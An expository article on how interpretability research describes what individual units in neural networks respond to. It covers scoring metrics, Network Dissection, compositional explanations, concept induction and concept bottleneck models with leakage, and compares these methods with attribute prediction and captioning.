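# Describing what a neural network's internal units respond to, compared with predicting image attributes and writing captions

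## Describing an image, predicting its attributes and describing a unit

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers. Training settles how the network computes these numbers, but in most networks nobody decides in advance what any one of them should stand for. Interpretability research tries to work this out after training. One branch records which inputs raise the number computed by a single part of the network, then proposes a word, a phrase or a longer text as that part's meaning. Such descriptions read much like the output of two older computer-vision tasks, predicting the attributes of objects and writing captions for images. They are harder to check because they make claims about the inside of a network rather than about a picture that anyone can look at.

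Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a lawn. An attribute predictor returns "furry, yes", and a captioner writes "a dog running on grass". A third network, an image classifier, contains a unit whose output rises whenever grass texture appears and stays near zero otherwise. The photograph raises the unit's output. The caption describes the photograph correctly, but it would be wrong as a description of the unit. The unit's output is just as high for an empty football pitch, and it stays near zero for a dog running on a beach.

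More photographs may not expose the mistake. If the unit responds to grass with or without a dog, and a collection contains only dogs, half of them on lawns and half on sofas, then "a dog on grass" is true of every image that activates the unit and of no other image in the collection. The phrase is still wrong, but showing this takes an image of a lawn without a dog. The phrase lacks fidelity, which means matching what the unit does in the model, as opposed to what is in the input.

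### How predictors and captioners learn, and who marks them

An attribute predictor learns from labels, which are human judgements (or machine substitutes for them) that a concept is present in an input. In *Learning to Predict Visual Attributes in the Wild*, Pham, Kafle and colleagues (2021) assembled labels for 620 attributes on 260,895 objects in photographs. There are 392,978 labels marking an attribute as present and 534,701 marking one as absent. The average object has fewer than four labels, so most combinations of object and attribute have none. The researchers' network gives a confidence for every attribute, and training reduces binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the confidence moves away from the label. They held back 31,819 objects for testing and compared the network's confidences with the labels. The best version reached a mean average precision of 68.3 out of 100,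 a score that is higher when objects with an attribute are ranked above objects without it.

Captioning models learn from sentences written by people instead of yes-or-no labels. They usually join a visual encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, to a language model, which turns those numbers into words (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025, *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*). For the widely used collection described in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) asked online workers to write five captions for each image, describing all the important parts of the scene and leaving out unimportant details. Evaluators compare a new caption with the human ones, or have a judge score it while looking at the picture. The workers did not always agree. Chen and colleagues found that someone who sees an elephant is likely to write "elephant", but that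 people use "bright" inconsistently. The human captions are still good enough to measure progress against, and in *CapArena* (2025), a comparison based on human preferences, the leading models matched or surpassed people at detailed captions.

### Why a hidden unit has no answer sheet

A unit is any part of a network that produces one number, its activation, for each input. The simplest unit is a single neuron. A channel of a convolutional network, which applies one learned filter across the whole image, is also a unit once its responses are reduced to one number. Units can also be directions in activation space, which are weighted sums of many neurons' activations, or features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns without labels to express the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

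Training ties each output unit to a category, so its meaning is known. Hidden units are not assigned categories, so their meanings have to be discovered. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, examined a classifier trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, including airfields, hangars and runways. They found that unit 150 in the last convolutional layer responded to airplanes. No training label marked airplanes, so the training labels could not confirm this description. In a different image collection, a simple threshold on the unit's activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy (chance is 50%).

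Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, prefer to test a proposed description of a unit by measuring how well it matches the unit's recorded behaviour. They are sceptical of showing people the images that activate the unit most and treating their description as the correct one. This method assumes that each unit has one correct description, but the researchers think many units have none, because the unit responds either to several unrelated things or to a graphical pattern for which there is no word.

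### Scoring a description against a unit

The measurement needs a probing dataset, a set of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ to run through the model. The activation vector $a$ lists the unit's activation $a_i$ on each input $x_i$. The concept vector $c$ lists whether the described concept is present in each input. Its entry $c_i$ is 1 if the concept is present in $x_i$, 0 if it is absent, or a fraction in between if, say, seven out of ten raters saw it.

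Three of the four common scores need plain yes-or-no values. Write $A_i = 1$ if the activation on $x_i$ is among the highest, for instance in the top 5%, and $A_i = 0$ otherwise. Write $C_i = 1$ if $c_i$ is at least 0.5, and $C_i = 0$ otherwise. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_i A_i C_i}{\sum_i A_i} \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\sum_i A_i C_i}{\sum_i C_i}$$

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_i A_i C_i}{\sum_i A_i + \sum_i C_i - \sum_i A_i C_i}$$

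Recall is the share of activating inputs that contain the concept. Precision is the share of inputs with the concept that activate the unit. Intersection over union, or IoU, divides the inputs that have both by the inputs that have either. Correlation skips the cut-offs and works on the raw numbers:

$$\text{correlation} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

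where $\mu$ is the mean of a vector and $\sigma$ its standard deviation.

Some papers treat the unit as a classifier for the concept, so they swap the names recall and precision, which causes confusion. The formulas above treat the description as a prediction and the unit's behaviour as the truth it has to match, as does *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023).

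Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the scores with an imaginary unit that activates only on pets. Its activation vector is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 for six images, which show a dog, a cat, a dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, in that order. The scores are for four possible descriptions of this unit. The correlations in the last column are calculated from the formula, and the other scores come from Oikarinen and colleagues.

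| Description | Concept vector | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

Recall is the same for "pet" and "animal" because every image that activates the unit shows an animal, and precision is the same for "pet", "dog" and "cat" because every dog and every cat activates it. IoU is highest for "pet" alone. Oikarinen and colleagues later built general tests of scoring formulas from this observation. The correlation for "animal" is undefined because all six images contain one, so the concept vector never varies and the formula divides by zero. Adding six photographs of furniture makes the correlation 0.58 and leaves the other three scores for "animal" unchanged.

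No formula can distinguish two descriptions that have the same concept vector. "Dog or cat" fits the six images exactly as well as "pet" does, and telling them apart would require a new image, such as one of a goldfish. The solution, as with the dogs on lawns, is to choose a probing dataset that includes such images.

Overly broad descriptions also occur in practice. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language-model feature that responds to the idiom of having something "under someone's belt" but whose description is just "belt". The texts that activate the feature do contain the word "belt", but new texts that a second language model wrote from the description did not reliably activate it.

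Descriptions of polysemantic units, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things, often have the opposite fault. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* shows a neuron that activates on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, with no shared property that anyone has found. A popular model of such a unit is an "or" of separate concepts. If half of the activating images show cats and half show cars, and every cat activates the unit, the description "cat" has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.5, because it leaves out the cars.

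### Four places where labels enter

An attribute predictor is both trained and evaluated on labels from people, such as judgements of which objects are furry. A method for describing units can use labels at four different points, and it may use them at some but not others.

Engineers can train a unit directly on the label "furry", which is then the unit's intended meaning. In the scene classifier that Bau and colleagues studied, labels were applied only to the output, and the airplane unit formed without a label of its own. The same researchers also studied a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to produce realistic images, trained on kitchen photographs without any human annotation. One of its middle layers still contained 19 units that matched whole objects and 41 that matched parts of objects.

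Filling in the concept vector requires labels for the probing data. Oikarinen and colleagues list the usual sources: an existing labelled dataset, human raters, a model that supplies pseudo-labels, or a generator that makes new inputs from a prompt, with the prompt as the label. Each source has its own errors. For example, when researchers use generated images of dogs, they often count every image in the comparison set as dog-free, although some may well show a dog.

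*Training the describer.* The describer is the model or procedure that produces the description. A captioner used as a describer has learnt from human captions to name the important parts of a scene. The texture of a lawn is seldom one of them, so the captioner could easily write "a dog running on grass" for the grass unit. A general language model used as a describer has learnt from human writing, but that writing may not have included any descriptions of units.

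The most familiar way to check a unit's description is to show people the inputs that activate the unit most and ask whether the description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall, so "animal" would pass as a description of a unit that responds only to pets. The check is popular because it needs labels only for the activating inputs, while most other scores need them for the whole probing dataset. A language model can replace the human raters. Puri and colleagues used GPT-4o mini and compared its ratings with those of the larger GPT-4o. The two models agreed in 93.4% of the cases where GPT-4o rated the concept absent, 79.3% of those where it rated the concept clearly present, and 44.8% of those in between.

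"Label-free" therefore needs a qualifier. It can mean only that nobody has labelled the units, or also that nobody has labelled the inputs. A method that is label-free in the looser sense can still take its whole vocabulary from human annotators.

### Three claims a description may make

Describing a unit as "grass" can be a claim about what activates the unit, what it contributes to the output, or whether the model relies on it. In a scene classifier, for instance, the second claim could be that the unit pushes the output towards "golf course", and the third that golf courses become hard to recognise without the unit. The four scores above test only the claim about activation.

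In language models, what activates a feature can differ a good deal from what the feature does to the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. When they amplified it, the model produced more text about war. Together, these observations suggest a feature for trade wars and bidding wars, which neither suggests alone. They also found that descriptions based on activating inputs were usually better at predicting what activates a feature, while those based on the output were better at predicting how amplification changes the text. Combining the two kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) measures how far the two sides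 coincide by taking the tokens (words or pieces of words) that activate a feature most and calculating the share that also rank among the tokens the feature promotes.

A unit can encode information that the model doesn't use, as Antverg and Belinkov (2021) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. To test whether a model uses a unit, researchers change or remove the unit's activation and see whether the output changes as the description predicts. Huang and colleagues give the example of a unit described as "years". Researchers give the model the text "The year after 2023 is", but replace the unit's activation with one from a run on a different year. If the unit carries the year, the answer should be based on the other year instead of 2023.

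Bau and colleagues removed units from their scene classifier by setting their output to zero. Four of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer, which responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, mattered most for recognising ski resorts. Without them, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Without the top 20, it fell to 53.5%, close to chance, while accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports the same pattern for single units. Removing one has little effect on overall accuracy but greatly reduces accuracy on a few classes. A test that measured only overall accuracy would therefore miss the unit's importance to those classes.

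A component's contribution to the output can also differ from the model's reliance on it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured both for whole layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters, on prompts that call for a fact. They measured contribution by how strongly a layer's own output favoured the predicted word, and reliance by replacing that output with one from another prompt and letting all the later layers react. For most prompts and layers, removing a layer's output in this way did less damage than the loss of its contribution alone would have done, even though removal may also disrupt later layers. In their examples, a later attention layer increased its own contribution after an earlier one was removed, which made up part of the loss. A small effect on removal is therefore weak evidence that a component was doing nothing.

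In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that nothing new switches on when a network appears to repair itself. They took four language models that judge statements true or false, found the one or two neurons that carried about half of the effect on the verdict, and gradually weakened the signal in these neurons instead of deleting it. Of 81 downstream directions, 52 were counterweights, meaning that their contribution to the verdict rose roughly in proportion as the signal weakened. The featured examples had opposed the verdict in the intact model, so removing the signal also removed the opposition to it, which made the total loss look smaller than the signal's contribution had been.

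An intervention that works as predicted may still mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) documents cases in which one direction in a network cleanly separates the inputs into two groups and pushing along another predictably changes the output, but the connection between the two directions is spurious. Such a pair passes the causal test, yet a description based on it would be wrong about how the model works.

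## Naming units with labelled images (Network Dissection)

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) names the channels of convolutional networks by checking which outlined objects or areas their activations match. It uses a large collection of images in which people have already outlined and labelled every lamp, wheel and patch of grass. A channel produces a small map of activations for each image, with one number per position, so the method can compare places within an image as well as whole images. A lamp channel should be active on the lamp and inactive on the wall beside it.

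The outlines come from Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled dataset", which merges five existing image collections and covers 1,197 concepts. These include 584 kinds of object, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures and 11 colours. Most labels apply to specific pixels, but scene and texture labels cover the whole image. A program assigned the colour names. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Coverage is uneven, with an average of 59,250 images per colour and 38 per scene.

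### From an activation map to a name

The researchers run every Broden image through the network and record the activation map of each unit $k$. They then set a threshold $T_k$ for that unit so that only 0.5% of its activations, counted over all positions in all images, lie above it. The maps are much coarser than the images. In VGG-16, a network that Bau and colleagues studied later, the last convolutional layers reduce an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a map of 14 by 14. The researchers therefore enlarge each map by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring values. The pixels that reach the threshold form the unit's mask $M_k(x)$ for image $x$. The annotators' mask for concept $c$ is $L_c(x)$, and the score is

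$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

This is the IoU from the previous section, computed over pixels instead of whole inputs. The sums skip images that have no labels of the concept's type, so an image without any object labels is not treated as containing no lamps. Network Dissection names each unit after the concept with the highest IoU, and counts the unit as a detector for that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

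Take ten images of 1,000 pixels each, all with object labels. Of the 10,000 pixels, the top 0.5% is 50 pixels. Suppose lamps cover 120 pixels and 30 of the 50 active pixels fall on them. Then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{30}{50 + 120 - 30} = \frac{30}{140} \approx 0.21$$

and the unit is a lamp detector. Now suppose that ceilings cover 1,500 pixels, and that all 50 active pixels of a second unit fall on ceilings. Its IoU is 50/1,500, or about 0.03, so it misses the cut-off even though it is never active anywhere else. In the terms of the previous section its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.03. The threshold leaves so few active pixels that a concept covering a lot of space cannot score well.

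Even good scores therefore look low. The ResNet-152 units that Bau and colleagues chose for their project page have IoUs between 0.087 and 0.293. The airplane unit described earlier separated airplanes from other objects well, but its IoU was only 0.09.

### What the masks are used for

Network Dissection is label-free in the looser sense, because nobody labels the units themselves. It still needs labelled images for more than a thousand concepts, so it is not label-free in the stricter sense.

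Engineers could use the same masks to train a segmentation model, which assigns a concept to each pixel, or an attribute predictor. Training would change the weights until the output fitted the masks, so the network would represent lamps because the engineers had trained it to. Network Dissection does not change the weights, so if a unit in a scene classifier overlaps with lamps, the overlap came from learning to classify scenes. A low score for a unit means only that the name does not fit, whereas a low score for a segmentation model means that it segments images poorly.

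Bau and colleagues tested whether people would accept the names by showing online workers 15 images for each unit, with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and asking whether a phrase described most of them. They included only units that people had been able to interpret. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, the workers accepted 71% of the method's names and 91% of descriptions written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) breaks the results down by type of concept. In the last layer, workers accepted texture names least often, at 39%, compared with 96% for human descriptions of the same units. For one unit, the method chose "chequered" where people had written "windows". Like any check on the most activating images, this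 one measures only recall.

### What the names showed about networks

Most units in early layers were named for colours and textures, while objects and parts became more common in later layers. Networks trained to recognise scenes had detectors for more distinct concepts than networks trained to recognise objects, perhaps because a scene is made up of many objects. Networks that learned without human labels, for instance by solving puzzles made from images, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. One of these networks, which had learned to colour in grey images, had almost no colour detectors. The list of concepts was the same for every network, so these differences must come from the networks.

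A unit's name can also change. Zhou and colleagues found one unit that responded to roads early in training and to airplanes later. When they retrained an object-recognition network to recognize scenes, 139 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer kept their concept.

Naming single units makes sense only if single units are special in some way. At each position in an image, a layer of 256 units produces 256 numbers, which are coordinates in a space with one axis per unit. Earlier research had found that random mixtures of units were as interpretable as single units. If that were right, any other set of axes would yield about as many names.

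Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the axes at random. With two units the idea is easy to follow. Let $a$ be the activation of a lamp unit and $b$ that of a bed unit. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with

$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{b-a}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The first of these is high on both lamps and beds, so neither name fits it well. The rotation loses no information, since reversing it recovers $a$ and $b$. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a full random rotation reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less.

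The rotation need not reduce accuracy, so a network's accuracy doesn't indicate whether its units can be named. If $f(x)$ is the layer's output, $g$ the rest of the network and $Q$ the rotation, then $g(Q^{T}Qf(x)) = g(f(x))$, so a network that first undoes the rotation gives the same answers. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers directly on rotated activations, accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without rotation.

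The experiment is also good evidence that the names in a layer are not mostly accidents, which is a concern because a list of 1,197 concepts could contain a match for almost any direction. The rotated directions matched far fewer concepts from the same list. However, this doesn't show that any particular name is correct.

### Removing the named units

In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues examined what activates a classifier's units and also tested whether the classifier relies on them. By then they had changed the method to use a threshold at the top 1% of activations, a list of 1,825 concepts, and masks from a segmentation model instead of from people. The segmentation model was imprecise, with a mean IoU of 23.4% on objects.

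The ski resort result described earlier was typical. For each of the 365 scene classes, the researchers removed the 20 units, out of 512, that mattered most to that class. Accuracy at telling the class from all others fell to 53.0% on average, where chance is 50%. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points on average. Units that were important to many classes tended to have higher IoUs.

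These removals test the units better than they test the names, because the researchers chose units by how much removing them harmed recognition and only then looked at the names. "Snow" and "mountain" are plausible names for units that help to recognise a ski resort, but the researchers did not use the names to predict the effect of removing the units.

Researchers took an image generator trained on pictures of churches and removed the 20 units in one layer with the highest IoU for "tree". The number of tree pixels in the generated images fell by 53.3%. Other objects stayed as they were, and the generator filled in parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. The effect matched the units' name, but nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other units must be able to produce trees too. Switching on 20 "door" units added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or sky, so a description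 of those units as "adds a door" would need to mention the surroundings.

### Where the names depend on the list, the images and the threshold

Network Dissection can only name units after concepts in Broden, as Bau and colleagues acknowledged in 2017. A unit that responds to a concept missing from Broden gets either no name or the nearest one available, which may be a poor match and still score above 0.04.

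The choice of images matters at least as much. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) named 123 units of one scene classifier twice, using two parts of Broden. Sixty of them received very different names. Unit 239 was "pool table" with the ADE20K images, at an IoU of 0.069, and "horse" with the Pascal images, at 0.171. Polysemanticity, where a unit responds to several things, doesn't seem to explain most of these differences, because the name from one collection usually scored below 0.04 on the other. The collections contain different things in different proportions. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20K images. The researchers recommend a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data.

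Bau and colleagues found that raising or lowering the IoU cut-off changes how many detectors each network has but not which networks have more. The activation threshold is harder to defend. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) object that explanations based on the highest activations leave most of a unit's behaviour undescribed. They divide the activations into several ranges and look for an explanation of each.

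### Combining concepts into formulas

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the Broden masks and the IoU score but allowed names to be logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Because there are far too many formulas to try them all, their search starts with the best single concepts, extends each with one more concept, keeps the ten best formulas and repeats. For a scene classifier's 512 last-layer units, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some of this gain comes from allowing longer formulas, which can hardly lower the best score on the same images.

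Some cases are more convincing than the average. The best single concept for unit 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, which was enough for the unit to count as a bullring detector under the 2017 rule. With three concepts, the name became "bullring OR pitch OR volleyball court" and the IoU rose to 0.12. With ten, the IoU reached 0.17, and the formula covered baseball, tennis and badminton but excluded football fields. The unit evidently responds to sports grounds in general.

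Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units with their ten-concept formulas and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% were polysemantic. For some of the meaningful units, a person still had to work out what the concepts had in common. For example, the objects in "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" all have vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

The researchers also used the formulas to find ways to fool the classifier. A unit that responded to water that was not blue contributed strongly to the class "swimming hole". When they coloured the water blue in such an image, the prediction changed to "grotto". Even so, they warn against treating the explanations as causal proof.

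The search can miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, built an algorithm that is guaranteed to find it, within the usual limits on the formula's form. Where concepts overlapped, 10 to 40% of the formulas found by the older kind of search were not the best.

Naming units no longer requires a fixed set of human-drawn masks either. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), La Rosa and Gilpin let the user type in any concepts, and a segmentation model draws the masks. One unit had been named "trade name, brand name, brand, marque" because ADE20K has no label for shops. After they added the missing concepts, the unit's new explanation scored higher than the old one. The user changes only the list of concepts, and a suggestion that fits the unit badly will score lower than the existing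 names.

The benefit is greatest for specialised networks. When a classifier of bird species was probed with ADE20K and its human masks, "pool table" was one of the best-matching concepts for the highest activations. But for ADE20K images, explanations based on human and machine masks shared only 56% of their labels at the highest activations. The labels often differed because the two used different words for nearly the same object.

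### Concept induction

In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) named neurons without using masks. They took the names from an ontology, a hierarchy of classes with logical relations between them, which had about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. For each of the 64 neurons in a late layer of a scene classifier, they collected the images that produced at least 80% of the neuron's maximum activation and those that produced at most 20%. A logic program then searched for the class, or combination of classes, that best separated the two groups. Candidates were scored by coverage, the share of all these images that they put in the correct group.

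Even with two million classes, an object that annotators did not list in an image still cannot contribute to a name, because the images connect to the ontology only through the listed objects.

The researchers tested each name on new images from a Google search. The neuron named "crosswalk" activated for 165 of 186 crosswalk images (88.7%), compared with 28.9% of the images found with other names. The test was needed because "bushes" had a coverage of 0.993 for the same neuron, yet only 48.1% of new images of bushes activated it.

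A name counts as confirmed if at least 80% of its images activate the neuron. This tests only precision, as the term is used here, so a neuron that activated on every image would pass under any name. A second test, Mann-Whitney U, partly makes up for this by checking whether activations tend to be higher on the named images than on the others. The method produced 19 different confirmed names, compared with 14 from GPT-4 and 5 from CLIP-Dissect, which needs no labelled images.

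In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2025), Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler repeated the procedure with a different network, InceptionV3, and a different collection, SUN2012. They trained the network on the ten largest scene categories, where it reached 92.7% validation accuracy, and again analysed 64 neurons. For each name they retrieved up to 100 images, using 80% of them for confirmation and the rest for the statistical test. They confirmed names for 32 neurons, and 29 of these also passed the statistical test. Four of the 32 show how much the confirmed names differ in quality:

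| Name | Share of the name's images that activate the neuron | Median activation, name's images | Median activation, other images | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crosswalk | 81.25% | 3.20 | 0.00 | < 0.00001 |
| snowy mountain (neuron 19) | 97.50% | 5.91 | 0.00 | < 0.00001 |
| fence | 98.75% | 3.07 | 1.61 | 0.00063 |
| field (neuron 50) | 83.75% | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.36 |

The first column comes from the confirmation images and the others from the images held back for the test. "Fence" has the highest share of the four, but its neuron is also active on most images the researchers found with other names. "Crosswalk" barely passes the 80% rule, but its neuron is much more specific. Six neurons were named "snowy mountain", which is also one of the ten categories the network had learned to recognise, so these names may partly reflect the training labels.

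The method can also work without object labels. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, described patches of farm images by computed properties such as edges and texture. Of 48,013 neuron-property pairs, 27.4% were confirmed on new images. The average confirmation rate was 40.2% in middle layers and 12.0% in deep ones, as would be expected if deep layers respond to things that edges and texture describe poorly.

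## Units trained on attribute labels (concept bottleneck models and probes)

Network Dissection and concept induction look for a unit's name after training. Engineers can also choose the names first and train one unit for each, as Koh, Nguyen and colleagues did in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One layer of their classifiers has a unit for every concept on a list, and the network has to classify the input from those units alone. Such a network needs no describer, because the engineers decided what each unit should mean. It is harder to establish whether the units learned those meanings, and the training labels are weak evidence that they did.

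### A layer with one unit per attribute

The standard example uses CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph $x$ has a species label $y$ and a list $c$ of labels for attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. A large image network $g$ turns $x$ into scores for 112 attributes, and a single linear layer $f$ turns those scores into a species prediction, $f(g(x))$. Each species' score is a weighted sum of the attribute scores, so a user can see how much "red wing" contributed.

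Training involves two penalties. The attribute loss is the same binary cross-entropy that attribute predictors use:

$$L_C = -\sum_{j=1}^{112}\left[c_j \log p_j + (1-c_j)\log(1-p_j)\right]$$

Here $p_j$ is the predicted probability of attribute $j$. Koh and colleagues gave extra weight to labels that mark an attribute as present, because labels that mark one as absent are about nine times as common. The species loss $L_Y$ is small when the model gives the correct species a high probability.

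They compared three ways to combine $g$ and $f$. In independent training, $g$ learns attributes from photographs and $f$ learns species from the attribute labels, so $f$ receives $g$'s predictions only at test time. In sequential training, $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from $g$'s scores, including its mistakes. Joint training adjusts both at once to reduce $L_Y + \lambda L_C$. When $\lambda$ is small, the attribute units can shift towards whatever helps to identify the species. For CUB the researchers used $\lambda = 0.01$.

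| Model | Species accuracy | Attribute error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 80.1% | 3.1% |
| Standard network without attribute labels | 82.5% | 9.3% |

The standard network has no attribute units, so the researchers measured its attribute error with probes, small classifiers trained to predict the attributes from its activations. On a second task, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, the bottleneck models used ten clinical concepts and were slightly more accurate than the standard network.

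The main attraction of a bottleneck is that a user can correct it. If the model predicts a black wing and the user sees a red one, the user changes the score and $f$ recomputes the species. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted attributes with the true labels, one group at a time (all the wing colours together, for instance). Accuracy on CUB rose substantially, especially for the independent model, whose $f$ had been trained on true labels. On the X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. But when they trained a joint X-ray model with too small a $\lambda$, supplying the true concepts made its grades slightly worse, because the scores $f$ had learned to use no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

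### What "red wing" means after a majority vote

CUB originally had 312 attributes, and for each photograph a single online worker, not a bird expert, marked which ones were present. The workers were inconsistent. For example, some called a belly red where others called it rufous, a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues say in their paper's appendix that they cleaned up the labels by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wing", every crow photograph received it. They then kept only the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species after the vote. They acknowledged that males, females and young birds of one species can look different, and that a photograph may not show the part in question.

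When attribute labels are set by majority vote within each species, a unit that does not respond to an attribute can match the labels better than one that does. Suppose a dataset has ten species with 50 photographs each, and red wings are visible in 30 photographs of species A, 40 of species B, 10 of species C and none of the rest. After the vote, all 100 photographs of A and B are labelled red-winged, and no others are. A unit that responds to visible red wings disagrees with these labels on 20 + 10 + 10 = 40 of the 500 photographs, so its accuracy is 92%. A unit that ignores wings and recognises species A and B by their beaks has an accuracy of 100%.

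The wrong unit therefore fits the labels better, both in training and in testing. As a description of the beak unit, "red wing" has a recall of 70/100 = 0.7 when measured against what the photographs show, because 30 of the photographs that activate the unit show no red wing. Its precision is 70/80, or about 0.88. Both scores are 1 when measured against the voted labels.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that in the real data the voted labels agree with the workers' original labels on only about 82% of image-attribute pairs. Koh and colleagues' units agree with the voted labels on about 97%, so they seem to reflect what is typical of the species as well as what is visible. Some of the 18% disagreement must be mistakes by the workers, which a good network could avoid. But agreement rose only to about 84% when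 Saralajew and colleagues kept just the labels that workers had marked as definite, so careless labelling is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

Classifiers trained to predict the species from the workers' original labels, without any photographs, reached at most 37.5% accuracy. Models that supposedly identify birds through these same attributes reach more than 70%, so they must get information from somewhere else. Some of that information may be legitimate, since a score can express a shade of red that a yes-or-no label cannot.

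Attribute labels discourage some shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that each species always appeared in one kind of place during training, then reassigned the places for the test. The joint model misidentified 48.2% of the test birds, and the standard network misidentified 62.7%. Several species share each attribute, so a forest or a coffee shop is a less reliable cue to an attribute than to a species. However, the experiment cannot detect the beak shortcut, because the beak moves to the new background with the rest of the bird.

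### Leakage

A unit can track its attribute fairly well and still pass on unrelated information, which researchers call leakage. Most bottleneck models are soft, meaning that $f$ receives a score or probability for each attribute instead of a yes or no, and the exact value can carry this extra information.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. They removed every 4 and every 5 from the data, kept equal numbers of odd and even digits, and trained a small network with two outputs, "is 4" and "is 5". The correct answer was always no, so the labels contained no information about whether a digit was odd. They then froze this network and trained another to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two probabilities. It was right 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The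 "is 4" probability, for example, depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". The probabilities therefore roughly preserve the arrangement of the digits by shape, which helps predict whether a digit is odd. This leakage occurred under sequential training, in which the attribute units never receive any signal about the final task, and joint training makes it even easier.

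In another experiment they drew three independent random numbers and asked whether at least two were positive. The model had units for the signs of the first two numbers only. Perfect yes-or-no labels for these two settle the answer when the signs agree, which is half the time, and otherwise leave a coin toss. The usual score for such a task is AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case ranks above a random "no" case, with ties counting half. Half of each kind fall in the undecided group, so a random pair ties with probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12$, and the best possible AUC is

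$$1 - \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 = 0.875$$

The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999. Its two units must also have carried information about the third number, and either unit alone predicted that number's sign with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a spare, unnamed unit did not prevent this leakage, because the spare unit did not reliably encode the missing concept. In a separate test with digits, making the units uncorrelated did not prevent leakage either.

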